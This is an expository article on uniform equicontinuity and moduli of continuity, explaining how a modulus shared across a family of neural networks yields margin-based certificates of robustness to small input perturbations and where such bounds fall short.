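# Uniform equicontinuity of model families and robustness certification

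## What does it mean for a family of functions to be equicontinuous?

In mathematical analysis, a family of functions is uniformly equicontinuous when one bound limits how much the output of any member can change for an input change of a given size. Analysts have used the idea since the 1880s, mostly to prove that sequences of functions have limits. It is also relevant to robustness certification, which tries to prove that a neural network's prediction will stay the same when somebody alters the input slightly. A certificate normally covers a single network for input changes up to a stated size, called the certified radius. But people who deploy networks usually have several, because they retrain, adapt and combine them, and each new version needs its own proof unless one bound covers the whole family.

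### Networks, norms and perturbations

A neural network is a function of an input $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and of parameters $\theta$, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In *Beyond Lipschitz*, Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026) write the standard feedforward network as a chain of layers, $f = f_k \circ \cdots \circ f_1$. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_i$, adds a bias vector $b_i$ and applies a simple nonlinear activation function $\phi_i$, so that $f_i(z) = \phi_i(W_i z + b_i)$. The parameters $\theta$ are all the $W_i$ and $b_i$. Each fixed $\theta$ gives one function $f_\theta$ of $x$, and letting $\theta$ range over a set $\Theta$ gives a family of functions, $\{f_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$.

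Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and more specialised data set. It changes $\theta$ to some $\theta'$, replacing one member of the family with another. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks by averaging or voting.

A perturbation is a change $\delta$ to the input, and the response is the resulting change in the output, $f(x+\delta) - f(x)$. A norm measures the size of each. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. A perturbation that shifts each of 100 coordinates by 0.1 has size 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ and size 1 in $\ell_2$, so a robustness claim needs to specify its norm. For matrices, the relevant norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's Euclidean length.

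An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to the input, deliberately chosen to make the network err. Because an attacker picks the worst $\delta$ available, a bound on the average response does not protect against it, so everything below concerns the worst case.

### Four kinds of continuity

Let $\mathcal F$ be a family of functions on a set $X$ of inputs. Four properties matter here, and all of them rest on the same implication. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there has to be a threshold $r > 0$ such that

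$$\|\delta\| < r \;\Longrightarrow\; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

whenever $x$ and $x+\delta$ both lie in $X$. (Textbooks usually write $\delta$ for the threshold; the letter $r$ avoids a clash with the perturbation.) The properties differ in how much one knows at the moment of choosing $r$.

| Property of the family | Order of the quantifiers | What $r$ may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Every member is continuous | $\forall \varepsilon\ \forall f\ \forall x\ \exists r$ | $\varepsilon$, $f$ and $x$ |
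| Every member is uniformly continuous | $\forall \varepsilon\ \forall f\ \exists r\ \forall x$ | $\varepsilon$ and $f$ |
| Pointwise equicontinuous | $\forall \varepsilon\ \forall x\ \exists r\ \forall f$ | $\varepsilon$ and $x$ |
| Uniformly equicontinuous | $\forall \varepsilon\ \exists r\ \forall f\ \forall x$ | $\varepsilon$ only |

Each condition in the middle column can be read as a game in which an opponent chooses everything to the left of $r$, a defender chooses $r$, and the opponent then chooses the rest. For plain continuity, the defender knows the function, the input and the tolerance before choosing $r$. For uniform equicontinuity, the defender knows only the tolerance, so the same $r$ must work for every function in the family and every input.

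The function $x^2$ is continuous everywhere on $[0,\infty)$, but no single $r$ works at every input. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $2x\delta + \delta^2$, so a perturbation of 0.01 changes it by 0.0201 at $x = 1$ and by just over 20 at $x = 1000$. On $[0,1]$, a single $r$ does work, because the output never changes by more than twice the perturbation. *Exercises on Uniform Continuity* (Michigan State University, 2006) asks the student to show this bound.

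The interval $[0,1]$ is compact, which for subsets of $\mathbb{R}^n$ means closed and bounded. Pointwise and uniform equicontinuity are equivalent on a compact domain, a lemma in UCLA's *Equicontinuity* (2023). To prove this, for each input $x$, let $r_x$ be a threshold that works for every $f$ in the family with tolerance $\varepsilon/2$. The balls of radius $r_x/2$ cover $X$, so by compactness finitely many of them, with centres $x_1, \dots, x_m$, also cover $X$. Let $r$ be half the smallest of their thresholds. If $\|\delta\| < r$, then $x$ lies within $r_{x_i}/2$ of some centre $x_i$, and $x + \delta$ lies within $r_{x_i}$ of it. Then $f(x)$ and $f(x + \delta)$ are both within $\varepsilon/2$ of $f(x_i)$, so they are within $\varepsilon$ of each other for every $f$ in the family.

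Image pixels have a fixed range, so images of a given size lie in a compact box. The dependence on $x$ can therefore always be removed in principle, which leaves only the dependence on $f$ to address.

### The modulus of continuity

Instead of answering one tolerance at a time, one can record all the answers in a single function. A modulus of continuity for $f$ is a function $\omega$ of perturbation size that bounds the response,

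$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le \omega(\|\delta\|) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

and that shrinks to zero with the perturbation. The smallest candidate is the largest response available at each size, or strictly its least upper bound:

$$\omega_f(t) = \sup_{x,\ \|\delta\| \le t} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|.$$

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Continuity, modulus of* traces the definition of the modulus of continuity to Henri Lebesgue in 1910 and notes that $\omega_f(t)$ tends to zero as $t \to 0$ exactly when $f$ is uniformly continuous.

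A shared modulus is a single $\omega$ that works for every member of a family. A family has one exactly when it is uniformly equicontinuous, and EDB, an online collection of definitions in analysis, lists the two as alternative definitions. Suppose first that $\omega$ is a shared modulus. Given $\varepsilon$, choose $r$ so small that $\omega(t) < \varepsilon$ for all $t < r$; this $r$ depends only on $\varepsilon$. Conversely, suppose the family is uniformly equicontinuous and set $\omega(t) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \omega_f(t)$. For each $\varepsilon$, uniform equicontinuity gives an $r$ such that $\omega(t) \le \varepsilon$ for every $t < r$, so $\omega(t) \to 0$ as $t \to 0$. This $\omega$ may be infinite for large $t$, but only small perturbations matter here.

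A uniformly equicontinuous family can also be viewed as a single uniformly continuous function, as nLab's *equicontinuous family of functions* states in general form. This function maps each input to the list of all the members' outputs, and the distance between two lists is the largest distance between corresponding entries. Any modulus of continuity shared by the family is also a modulus of continuity for this function.

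The simplest shared modulus is linear, $\omega(t) = Lt$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the smallest number such that the response never exceeds $L$ times the perturbation. A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper limit on that constant, and it may be very loose. If every member of a family has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, then $r = \varepsilon/L$ works for all of them. A Hölder family has $\omega(t) = Mt^\alpha$, with $M$ and the exponent $\alpha$ fixed and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the threshold becomes $(\varepsilon/M)^{1/\alpha}$. The standard example is the square root on $[0,1]$, with $\alpha = 1/2$. It has no Lipschitz constant because its slope is infinite at zero, but its response to a perturbation of size $t$ never exceeds $\sqrt{t}$.

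The shape of $\omega$ determines how large a perturbation a given tolerance $\varepsilon$ permits. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the permitted perturbation with a Lipschitz modulus and quarters it with a square-root modulus. Dölz and colleagues give a function that is neither Lipschitz nor Hölder, with modulus $\omega(t) = 1/(2 - \ln t)$ on $[0,1]$. With that modulus, keeping the response under 0.1 requires a perturbation under $e^{-8}$, about 0.0003, and keeping it under 0.05 requires one under $e^{-18}$, about 0.00000002. A family that shares this modulus is uniformly equicontinuous, but knowing this would be almost useless for certification.

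A Lipschitz line can also overestimate how much the output changes. Their example is $\tanh$ on $[-100, 100]$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The line $\omega(t) = t$ allows a change of 200 across the interval, but the output stays between $-1$ and 1, so the true change is less than 2. Unlike a single Lipschitz constant, the modulus $\omega_f$ reflects this flattening.

### A family of Lipschitz functions with no shared modulus

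The functions $f_n(x) = \sin(nx)$ on $[0,1]$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, are all smooth and take values between $-1$ and $1$. The Lipschitz constant of $f_n$ is $n$, because its slope $n\cos(nx)$ never exceeds $n$ in absolute value and equals $n$ at $x = 0$. For each $f_n$ separately, $r = \varepsilon/n$ is a valid threshold.

No single threshold works for every $f_n$. Moving the input from $0$ to $\pi/(2n)$ moves the output of $f_n$ from $\sin 0 = 0$ to $\sin(\pi/2) = 1$, so a shared modulus would have to satisfy $\omega(\pi/(2n)) \ge 1$ for every $n \ge 2$. But $\pi/(2n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so $\omega(\delta)$ cannot shrink to zero with $\delta$, and there is no shared modulus. Any neighbourhood of any input, however small, contains a whole wave of $f_n$ once $n$ is large enough, so the family is not equicontinuous at any point of the interval.

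Compare the family of all differentiable functions on $[0,1]$ with slope at most 3 in absolute value. By the mean value theorem, the response of any member equals its slope at some point between $x$ and $x + \delta$, times $\delta$. So

$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| = |f'(c)|\,|\delta| \le 3|\delta|,$$

and $\omega(t) = 3t$ is a shared modulus. This is the example that Brown University's *Lecture 3* (2022) gives with a general constant in place of 3. The family is infinite, and it contains functions that oscillate as fast as one likes, since $\frac{3}{n}\sin(nx)$ belongs to it for every $n$. What it rules out is steepness. It also contains every polynomial $a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2$ with $a_1$ and $a_2$ between $-1$ and 1, whatever the value of $a_0$, because a constant cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The bias of a network's last layer drops out of the response in the same way when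 no activation follows it.

Uniform equicontinuity neither implies bounded outputs nor follows from them. The constants $a_0$ can be arbitrarily large in a uniformly equicontinuous family, while the sine waves never exceed 1 and have no shared modulus. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026), for instance, proves that when $\theta$ stays in a compact set and the activations meet a growth condition, the outputs of all the networks $g_\theta$ obey one bound of the form $M_0(K_0' + K_1\|x\|)$. A separate argument is needed to establish whether these networks also share a modulus, and whether that modulus is usable.

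### Finite families

Any finite set of uniformly continuous functions is uniformly equicontinuous. Give the members moduli $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$ and take the largest at each perturbation size:

$$\omega(t) = \max\{\omega_1(t), \dots, \omega_m(t)\}.$$

This bounds every response, and it shrinks to zero because finitely many functions that each shrink to zero eventually all lie below any given $\varepsilon$. In terms of thresholds, the smallest of $r_1, \dots, r_m$ works for every function, and it is positive because there are finitely many of them, all positive. This argument fails for the sine waves because their infinitely many thresholds $\varepsilon/n$ have no positive lower bound. The textbook section *Equicontinuity and the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem* mentions the finite case and adds that the definition is "really interesting" only for infinite sets.

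Any finite set of Lipschitz networks is automatically equicontinuous, whether it contains ten networks or ten thousand, so the property by itself is trivial for a fixed collection of such models. The remaining questions are how large the shared modulus of continuity is and whether it also holds for the next model trained.

A family's shared bound depends on its largest Lipschitz constant, so a single model can make the bound much looser. Suppose a team has five fine-tuned versions of a classifier, with Lipschitz constants 4, 7, 9, 12 and 300. The smallest shared Lipschitz modulus is $300t$, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the shared threshold is about 0.0003. Without the fifth model, the threshold would be about 0.008, roughly 25 times larger.

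Finding these constants is a separate problem. Dölz and colleagues estimate a modulus from data by taking the largest change in output between any two data points no further apart than $t$. They checked the method on one-layer affine networks, where the Lipschitz constant is exactly the spectral norm of the weight matrix. On a data set of California house prices, the exact constant was 1.12 and the estimate was 1.11. Such an estimate can be too low but never too high, because a finite sample of pairs may miss the pair with the largest change. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) also uses sampling, with a rule that distributes the samples unevenly over the input space. Estimates from finite samples help in comparing models, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

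The maximum over a finite list also doesn't bound the constant of a function outside the list. If the team fine-tunes a sixth version tomorrow, its constant may be 5 or 5,000. To cover that version in advance, the team has to define the family by a rule, such as all networks with parameters in some set $\Theta$, and prove a bound for every member, including networks nobody has trained. Such a family is infinite, so uniform equicontinuity is no longer automatic.

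### What the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem adds

The simplest form of the classical theorem on equicontinuous families is that if a sequence of functions on a closed interval $[a,b]$ is bounded and uniformly equicontinuous, then some subsequence converges uniformly, meaning that the largest gap between the functions and their limit tends to zero. Neither condition can be dropped. The constant functions $f_n = n$ are equicontinuous but unbounded, the sine waves are bounded but not equicontinuous, and neither sequence has a uniformly convergent subsequence.

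According to Koetsier and van Mill's *By Their Fruits Ye Shall Know Them*, Giulio Ascoli introduced the equicontinuity assumption in 1884, when he extended to functions the theorem that every bounded infinite set of points has a limit point. Cesare Arzelà generalised the result in 1889 and showed that a continuous real-valued quantity on a closed family of this kind attains a maximum and a minimum.

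The proof turns on replacing functions by their values at finitely many inputs. Choose $r$ for the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and choose anchor points $x_1, \dots, x_m$ so that every input lies within $r$ of one of them. Sort the functions by their values at the anchors, using cells of width $\varepsilon$. Since the outputs are bounded, there are finitely many combinations of cells. Two functions $f$ and $g$ with the same combination satisfy, for any $x$ and a nearby anchor $x_i$,

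$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - g(x_i)| + |g(x_i) - g(x)| \le 3\varepsilon.$$

At least one combination must contain infinitely many terms of an infinite sequence. Repeating the sorting within that combination for ever smaller $\varepsilon$, and keeping one later term at each stage, gives the convergent subsequence.

The proof also shows that, for any given error, a finite list of functions approximates every member of a bounded equicontinuous family to within that error. The list can be very long. For functions on $[0,1]$ with slope at most 3 and values between $-1$ and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 requires 15 anchors with 20 cells each. This crude count gives $20^{15}$ combinations, about $3 \times 10^{19}$, for a single input coordinate.

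The converse also holds, and its proof uses the finite case. Suppose every member of $\mathcal F$ is within $\varepsilon/3$ of one of finitely many continuous functions on a compact domain. These functions have a common threshold for the tolerance $\varepsilon/3$, and by the same three-term estimate, that threshold works for all of $\mathcal F$ at tolerance $\varepsilon$. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) states the equivalence for functions between general metric spaces, as a step towards guarantees for networks that solve differential equations.

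*A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (Amran, Gilat and Levie, 2026) uses equicontinuity to bound the gap between training error and test error. It defines a distance between graphs under which a class of graph-processing networks is uniformly equicontinuous and finitely many small balls cover the space of inputs. The resulting bound shrinks to zero as the training set grows. A shared modulus always depends on how distance between inputs is measured, and the paper describes a tradeoff in choosing that distance. A distance that brings all graphs close together makes the space easy to cover, but if it brings them too close, the networks become discontinuous.

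The theorem has two consequences for certification. First, if every function in a convergent sequence has modulus $\omega$, meaning $|f_n(x+\delta) - f_n(x)| \le \omega(\|\delta\|)$, then letting $n$ grow gives the same inequality for the limit. So if all the saved versions of a model in a training run satisfy this bound and their outputs converge, the limiting model satisfies it too. Second, by Arzelà's addition, a closed and bounded equicontinuous family on a compact domain has, for any given input and perturbation, a member whose response is at least as large as every other member's. The theorem does not identify that member or give the size of its response, so a numerical bound still has to come from $\omega$.

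## How does a shared modulus certify the responses of every model in a family?

A shared modulus $\omega$ bounds how much a perturbation of a given size can change the output of any model in a family. If the models output a number, such as a house price, this bound is already a certificate. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$, any perturbation $\delta$ with $\omega(\|\delta\|) < \varepsilon$ changes every model's output by less than $\varepsilon$. Classifiers need one more step because they output a class, which cannot change by a small amount.

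### Why the modulus goes on the scores

A classifier that assigns one of finitely many classes to each input in a connected space $X$ is discontinuous somewhere unless it gives every input the same class. A space is connected if it is not the union of two disjoint, non-empty open sets. For example, the box of all images of a given size is connected because a straight line within the box joins any two images. If the classifier were continuous, all inputs sufficiently close to any input $x$ would get the same class as $x$, so the inputs in each class would form an open set. If it also used two or more classes, one class and the union of the others would be two disjoint, non-empty open sets that make up $X$, which contradicts connectedness.

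No modulus of continuity can hold across such a jump. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who call a classifier Lipschitz mean that its scores are Lipschitz. The network computes a vector $F(x) = (F_1(x), \dots, F_K(x))$ with one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores change continuously even where the class jumps, so the modulus bounds the response of $F$. Many networks end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities but preserves their order, so one can work with the scores before the softmax.

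### The margin certificate

Let $c$ be the predicted class at $x$. The margin is its lead over the runner-up,

$$m(x) = F_c(x) - \max_{j \ne c} F_j(x).$$

A perturbation can change the class only by using up this lead. Write $\Delta = F(x+\delta) - F(x)$ for the response, so that $\|\Delta\|_2 \le \omega(\|\delta\|_2)$. For any rival class $j$,

$$F_c(x+\delta) - F_j(x+\delta) = F_c(x) - F_j(x) + \Delta_c - \Delta_j \ge m(x) - |\Delta_c| - |\Delta_j|.$$

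Since $(a+b)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$, the sum $|\Delta_c| + |\Delta_j|$ is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2$. The worst case is a response that lowers the top score and raises the rival's by equal amounts. The class therefore cannot change as long as

$$\sqrt2\,\omega(\|\delta\|_2) < m(x).$$

If $\omega$ never decreases as perturbations grow, which is always true of the smallest modulus, then checking this at one size $r$ covers all smaller perturbations too. For Lipschitz scores, $\omega(t) = Lt$, and the certified radius is

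$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved the Lipschitz version in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). Their proof uses $L$ only to bound the length of $\Delta$, so it works with any modulus. With $\omega(t) = M\sqrt t$, for example, the radius is $m(x)^2/(2M^2)$, so halving the margin quarters the radius.

The factor $\sqrt2$ cannot be smaller in general. For example, the model $F$ with one input coordinate and two scores, $F_1(x) = Lx/\sqrt2$ and $F_2(x) = -Lx/\sqrt2$, has Lipschitz constant exactly $L$. At $x > 0$ the margin is $\sqrt2\,Lx$, so the certified radius is $x$, which is the distance to the decision boundary at zero. A perturbation of that size can produce a tie, so the inequality must be strict.

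*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the factor as $2^{1-1/p}$ when the $\ell_p$ norm measures both perturbation and response. In $\ell_\infty$ the factor is 2, because the top score can fall by $\omega$ while the rival rises by $\omega$. In $\ell_1$ it is 1, because the fall and the rise can total at most $\omega$.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a bound on $L$. Multiplying all scores by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged and multiplies both the margin and $L$ by 10, so the radius stays the same.

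### How far the radius can fall short

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different class, and it can be far below the true distance. For example, let $F_1(x) = 100x + 1$ and $F_2(x) = 100x$. The first score exceeds the second by 1 at every input, so no perturbation can change the prediction. But the Lipschitz constant is $100\sqrt2$, so the certified radius is only 0.005. The constant includes changes common to both scores, which cancel in their difference.

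Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, avoid this by bounding the slope of each difference $F_c - F_j$ instead of each score. For linear scores $F_j(x) = \langle w_j, x\rangle$, their $\ell_2$ radius is

$$\min_{j \ne c} \frac{\langle w_c - w_j,\, x\rangle}{\|w_c - w_j\|_2},$$

which is the exact distance to the boundary. They also bound the slope only within a ball around $x$. An ideal robust classifier, they argue, is almost flat inside each class and steep in between, so a global constant reflects the steep zones even for inputs far from them. In their experiments the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than bounds built from global constants. A family can use the same refinement. If a shared modulus bounds the change in every score difference directly, the condition is $\omega(\|\delta\|) < m(x)$,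 without the $\sqrt2$.

Even an exact Lipschitz constant does not always give the exact distance to the decision boundary. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) describes an input that lies exactly $\varepsilon$ from the boundary but that neither a global nor a local Lipschitz constant can certify at radius $\varepsilon$. A small certified radius therefore does not prove that a prediction is fragile.

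Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each step loses on a small image classifier. With ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the successful perturbations found by the DeepFool attack had a median size of 0.97. Most of this roughly 80-fold gap came from the bound on $L$, which was about 40 times the largest slope they could find. The true constant may be higher than any slope they found, so 40 may overstate the looseness. They then trained the same network to keep its margins large relative to $L$. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, and the median ratio of successful attack size to certified radius fell to 1.72.

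### One modulus, many margins

For a family with a shared modulus $\omega$, the argument above applies to each member $f$ with its own margin $m_f(x)$. The class that $f$ predicts at $x$ cannot change while $\sqrt2\,\omega(\|\delta\|_2) < m_f(x)$. The difficult part is proving that $\omega$ is a modulus for the whole family, which only has to be done once. Finding a margin takes one forward pass (one run of the network on $x$), so a new version of a model gets its certificate along with its first prediction, provided that it belongs to the family.

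Suppose three models share the Lipschitz bound $L = 2$ and all predict the same class at some input, with margins of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.15. A perturbation of size 0.1 can reduce each margin by at most $\sqrt2 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.1 \approx 0.283$.

| Model | Margin at $x$ | Certified radius, $m/(2\sqrt2)$ | Lower bound on the margin after a perturbation of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.318 | 0.617 |
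| B | 0.6 | 0.212 | 0.317 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.053 | −0.133 |

None of the three predictions can change under perturbations smaller than 0.053. At size 0.1, the predictions of models A and B provably stay the same, but C's may change. An ensemble of the three has its own margin, which depends on how it combines their outputs.

The steepest model in the family determines the shared bound, so the bound can give the other models smaller certified radii than separate analyses would. If C's own Lipschitz constant were 0.5, a separate analysis would certify it up to $0.15/(0.5\sqrt2) \approx 0.212$, four times the radius that the shared bound gives.

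An infinite family may have no smallest certified radius. If the margins at $x$ are $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$, then each member has a positive certified radius, but no positive radius is certified for every member. Uniform equicontinuity limits how fast the scores can change, but a common radius at $x$ also requires a positive lower bound on the margins.

### Small responses can still be opposite

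A shared modulus proves only that every model's response is small. It does not prove that the models respond in similar ways or that they predict the same class. In the example above, we know that the three models agree at $x$ only from running them.

The functions $f(x) = Lx$ and $g(x) = -Lx$ both have Lipschitz constant $L$, so they share the modulus $\omega(t) = Lt$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $f$ by $L\delta$ and $g$ by $-L\delta$. Both changes are within the bound given by the modulus, but they have opposite signs.

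Models that share a modulus can also make different predictions. For example, a model with constant scores $(1, 0)$ and a model with constant scores $(0, 1)$ share the smallest possible modulus, $\omega = 0$, because their scores never change, but they predict different classes on every input.

Two models with similar responses can still make different predictions. Adding a constant vector to a model's scores leaves every response unchanged, but it can change which score is highest. Models can also make the same predictions with very different responses. For example, two models with scores $(2 + \sin 1000x,\ 0)$ and $(2 - \sin 1000x,\ 0)$ always predict the first class, although their responses are opposite and their first scores are very steep.

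Trained networks show such differences too. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that similar deep models can have inconsistent predictions and substantially different gradients. For a very small perturbation $\delta$, a score's response is approximately its gradient multiplied by $\delta$, so models with different gradients can respond differently even where they predict the same class.

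How different can the responses of two members be? Let $D$ be the difference between them:

$$D = [f(x+\delta) - f(x)] - [g(x+\delta) - g(x)].$$

Each bracket has norm at most $\omega(\|\delta\|)$, so $\|D\| \le 2\,\omega(\|\delta\|)$. This is the modulus version of a rule that Luo and colleagues prove for Lipschitz constants, which add when one adds two functions. Grouping the same four terms by input instead of by model gives

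$$D = [f(x+\delta) - g(x+\delta)] - [f(x) - g(x)],$$

and each bracket is now at most the largest gap between the two models' outputs. Together,

$$\|D\| \le \min\bigl\{\,2\,\omega(\|\delta\|),\ 2\sup_z \|f(z) - g(z)\|\,\bigr\}.$$

The opposite lines $Lx$ and $-Lx$ reach the bound $2\omega(\|\delta\|) = 2L|\delta|$ for every perturbation, so knowing the modulus alone cannot give anything better.

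With $L = 2$ and outputs that never differ by more than 0.01, the two bounds are $4\|\delta\|$ and 0.02, which are equal at a perturbation of size 0.005. For larger perturbations, the bound from the closeness of the outputs is tighter, and it can also show that both models respond in the same direction. If a perturbation raises $f$'s score for some class by 0.05, it raises $g$'s score for that class by at least 0.03. Much smaller perturbations may change both scores by less than 0.02, and the changes can then be in opposite directions. A constant offset between the models cancels in $D$, so one can subtract it before measuring the gap between their outputs.

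### Comparing two models on finitely many inputs

The second bound requires the largest gap between two models over all inputs, and nobody can run them on all inputs. With a shared modulus, finitely many are enough. Choose points $z_1, \dots, z_N$ such that every input lies within distance $h$ of at least one of them. Such a set is called a net. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\eta$ at every point of the net. Between any input $x$ and the nearest net point, each model's output changes by at most $\omega(h)$, so the three-term estimate from the proof of the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem gives

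$$\|f(x) - g(x)\| \le \eta + 2\,\omega(h).$$

This also limits the difference between their responses to $2\eta + 4\,\omega(h)$.

The shared modulus is essential. The zero function and $\sin(100\pi x)$ agree at $0, 0.01, 0.02, \dots, 1$, so $\eta = 0$ on a net with $h = 0.005$, but they differ by 1 halfway between neighbouring points. The sine has a slope of up to $100\pi \approx 314$, so a shared modulus with a small $L$ would exclude it.

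Closeness of the scores can prove that predictions agree, by the same reasoning as the margin certificate. Replace the response $\Delta$ with the difference between the two models' score vectors at $x$. If

$$m_f(x) > \sqrt2\,\bigl(\eta + 2\,\omega(h)\bigr),$$

then $g$ predicts the same class at $x$ as $f$ does. One does not have to run $g$ on $x$ to know this. Adding $\omega(r)$ inside the bracket extends the guarantee to $g$'s prediction after any perturbation of size up to $r$.

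With $L = 2$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $h = 0.02$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt2 \cdot 0.09 \approx 0.127$. Model C's margin of 0.15 exceeds this, so any member of the family within 0.01 of C on the net predicts C's class at $x$. The remaining margin of 0.023 certifies that member's prediction within a radius of about 0.008 around $x$. On a coarser net with $h = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.297, and the argument still works for reference models with the margins of A or B, but not for C.

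This is difficult in practice because the number of points in a net grows quickly with the input dimension. One also has to know $\omega$ beforehand and cannot determine it from samples. Dölz and colleagues prove that if every input lies within $r/2$ of a sample point, the modulus measured on the samples falls short of the true $\omega(t)$ by at most $3\,\omega(r)$, for $t \ge r$. This bound shows how fast the estimate improves as the samples become denser, but it contains the unknown modulus.

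### Agreement across a whole family

A net compares two models at a time, whereas Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, asks when every member of an infinite family must predict the same class, including members that nobody has trained. A fixed encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a classification head computes the class scores from the embedding. Let $M_c(z)$ be the score of class $c$ at embedding $z$ minus the highest other score. The family contains every head for which each $M_c$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_M$ and the correct class leads by at least a known amount $m_i$ at each labelled embedding $z_i$.

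These conditions restrict what any head in the family can do at an unlabelled embedding $u$. If $z_i$ has label $c$, then

$$M_c(u) \ge m_i - L_M\|u - z_i\|.$$

If $z_i$ has some other label, that label beats $c$ by at least $m_i$ at $z_i$, so

$$M_c(u) \le -m_i + L_M\|u - z_i\|.$$

A negative upper bound means that no head in the family predicts $c$ at $u$. Khosravani's method outputs a label when the bounds leave only one possible label and otherwise abstains. With $L_M = 2$ and $m_i = 0.9$, the label of $z_i$ holds for every embedding closer than 0.45 to $z_i$. This radius has no factor of $\sqrt2$ because $L_M$ bounds how fast the margin itself changes. The method also compares lower bounds with rivals' upper bounds, but a strictly positive lower bound for $c$ is enough, since it means that $c$ has the highest score. Adding a label obtained this way to the labelled data gives no new information,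 because every head in the family already agrees with it.

Khosravani tested the method on the test images of CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN, which contains photographed house-number digits. The share of images that received a label depended heavily on which ones the experimenter labelled first. On CIFAR-10, with 50 of the 10,000 images labelled, the method could reach at most 80% of the images when the 50 were chosen to have as many others nearby as possible. Random choice gave 51%, and choosing images as far apart as possible gave 14%. On SVHN, the share reached by the first strategy fell from 78% with 0.5% of the images labelled to 61% with 5% labelled. The head was retrained on the new labels, which changed its margins and Lipschitz bound and therefore the family.

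This result is the closest published counterpart to the family certificate above, but it concerns distances between embeddings. Certifying an altered photograph would also require a Lipschitz bound for the encoder. The encoder had already been trained on the data sets' training images, so the 80% did not depend on the 50 labels alone.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

None of these arguments uses the true class of $x$. If models A, B and C all classify a picture of a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees that all three will still classify it as a cat after any perturbation within the radius of 0.053. Khosravani also distinguishes agreement from correctness, and shows that correctness requires further assumptions, such as well-separated classes in the embedding space.

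Brau and colleagues therefore measure certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. For a family, this becomes the share of inputs on which every member meets both conditions. It is at most the worst member's share, and it can be much lower if the members fail on different inputs. Requiring correctness also prevents a trivial solution. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if training demands an extremely large radius, constant functions become optimal. A constant classifier has an infinite certified radius at every input, but its certified robust accuracy is only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

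## Do ordinary neural networks share a useful modulus?

The certificates above start from a shared modulus $\omega$. A short compactness argument proves that such a modulus exists for ordinary networks with bounded parameters, but finding one small enough to certify anything is much harder. In one recent attempt on a language model, matching the accuracy of an unconstrained model required a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$.

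### Bounded parameters guarantee a shared modulus

Write the network's output as $f(\theta, x)$, a function of the parameters and the input together. Suppose that $f$ is continuous, that $\theta$ ranges over a compact set $\Theta$, and that $x$ ranges over a compact set $X$. Then the set of all pairs $(\theta, x)$ is compact too, and a continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous. So for every $\varepsilon$ there is an $r$ such that

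$$\|(\theta', x') - (\theta, x)\| < r \;\Longrightarrow\; \|f(\theta', x') - f(\theta, x)\| < \varepsilon.$$

When $\theta' = \theta$, the distance between the pairs is $\|x' - x\|$. Since $r$ depends on neither $\theta$ nor $x$, the family $\{f_\theta\}$ is uniformly equicontinuous.

Standard feedforward networks meet the conditions. Matrix multiplication, addition and the usual activation functions are continuous in both the parameters and the inputs, and images lie in a compact box. If a parameter set is bounded but not closed, we can use its closure instead. The common 32-bit number format also bounds the parameters, since it cannot represent finite values above about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. All networks of one architecture that can be stored in this format therefore share a modulus on the image box.

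That modulus may be too large to be useful. For example, the models $f_\theta(x) = \theta x$ on $[0,1]$, with $|\theta| \le 3.4 \times 10^{38}$, form a uniformly equicontinuous family whose smallest shared modulus is $\omega(t) = 3.4 \times 10^{38}\,t$. The compactness proof shows that some positive $r$ exists, but not how to compute it.

### Unbounded weights rule it out

Without a limit on $\theta$, even the family $\theta x$ has no shared modulus. Neither does any class of networks that can approximate every continuous function on a compact domain as closely as one likes. By the universal approximation theorem, networks with one hidden layer and any of the common activations form such a class if the number of neurons is unlimited.

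Suppose such a class had a shared modulus $\omega$. Every continuous function on the domain is a uniform limit of networks in the class, and the discussion of the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem showed that a uniform limit of functions with modulus $\omega$ also has modulus $\omega$. Every continuous function on the domain would therefore have modulus $\omega$, including all the sine waves $\sin(nx)$. But the sine waves have no shared modulus, so the class can't have one either.

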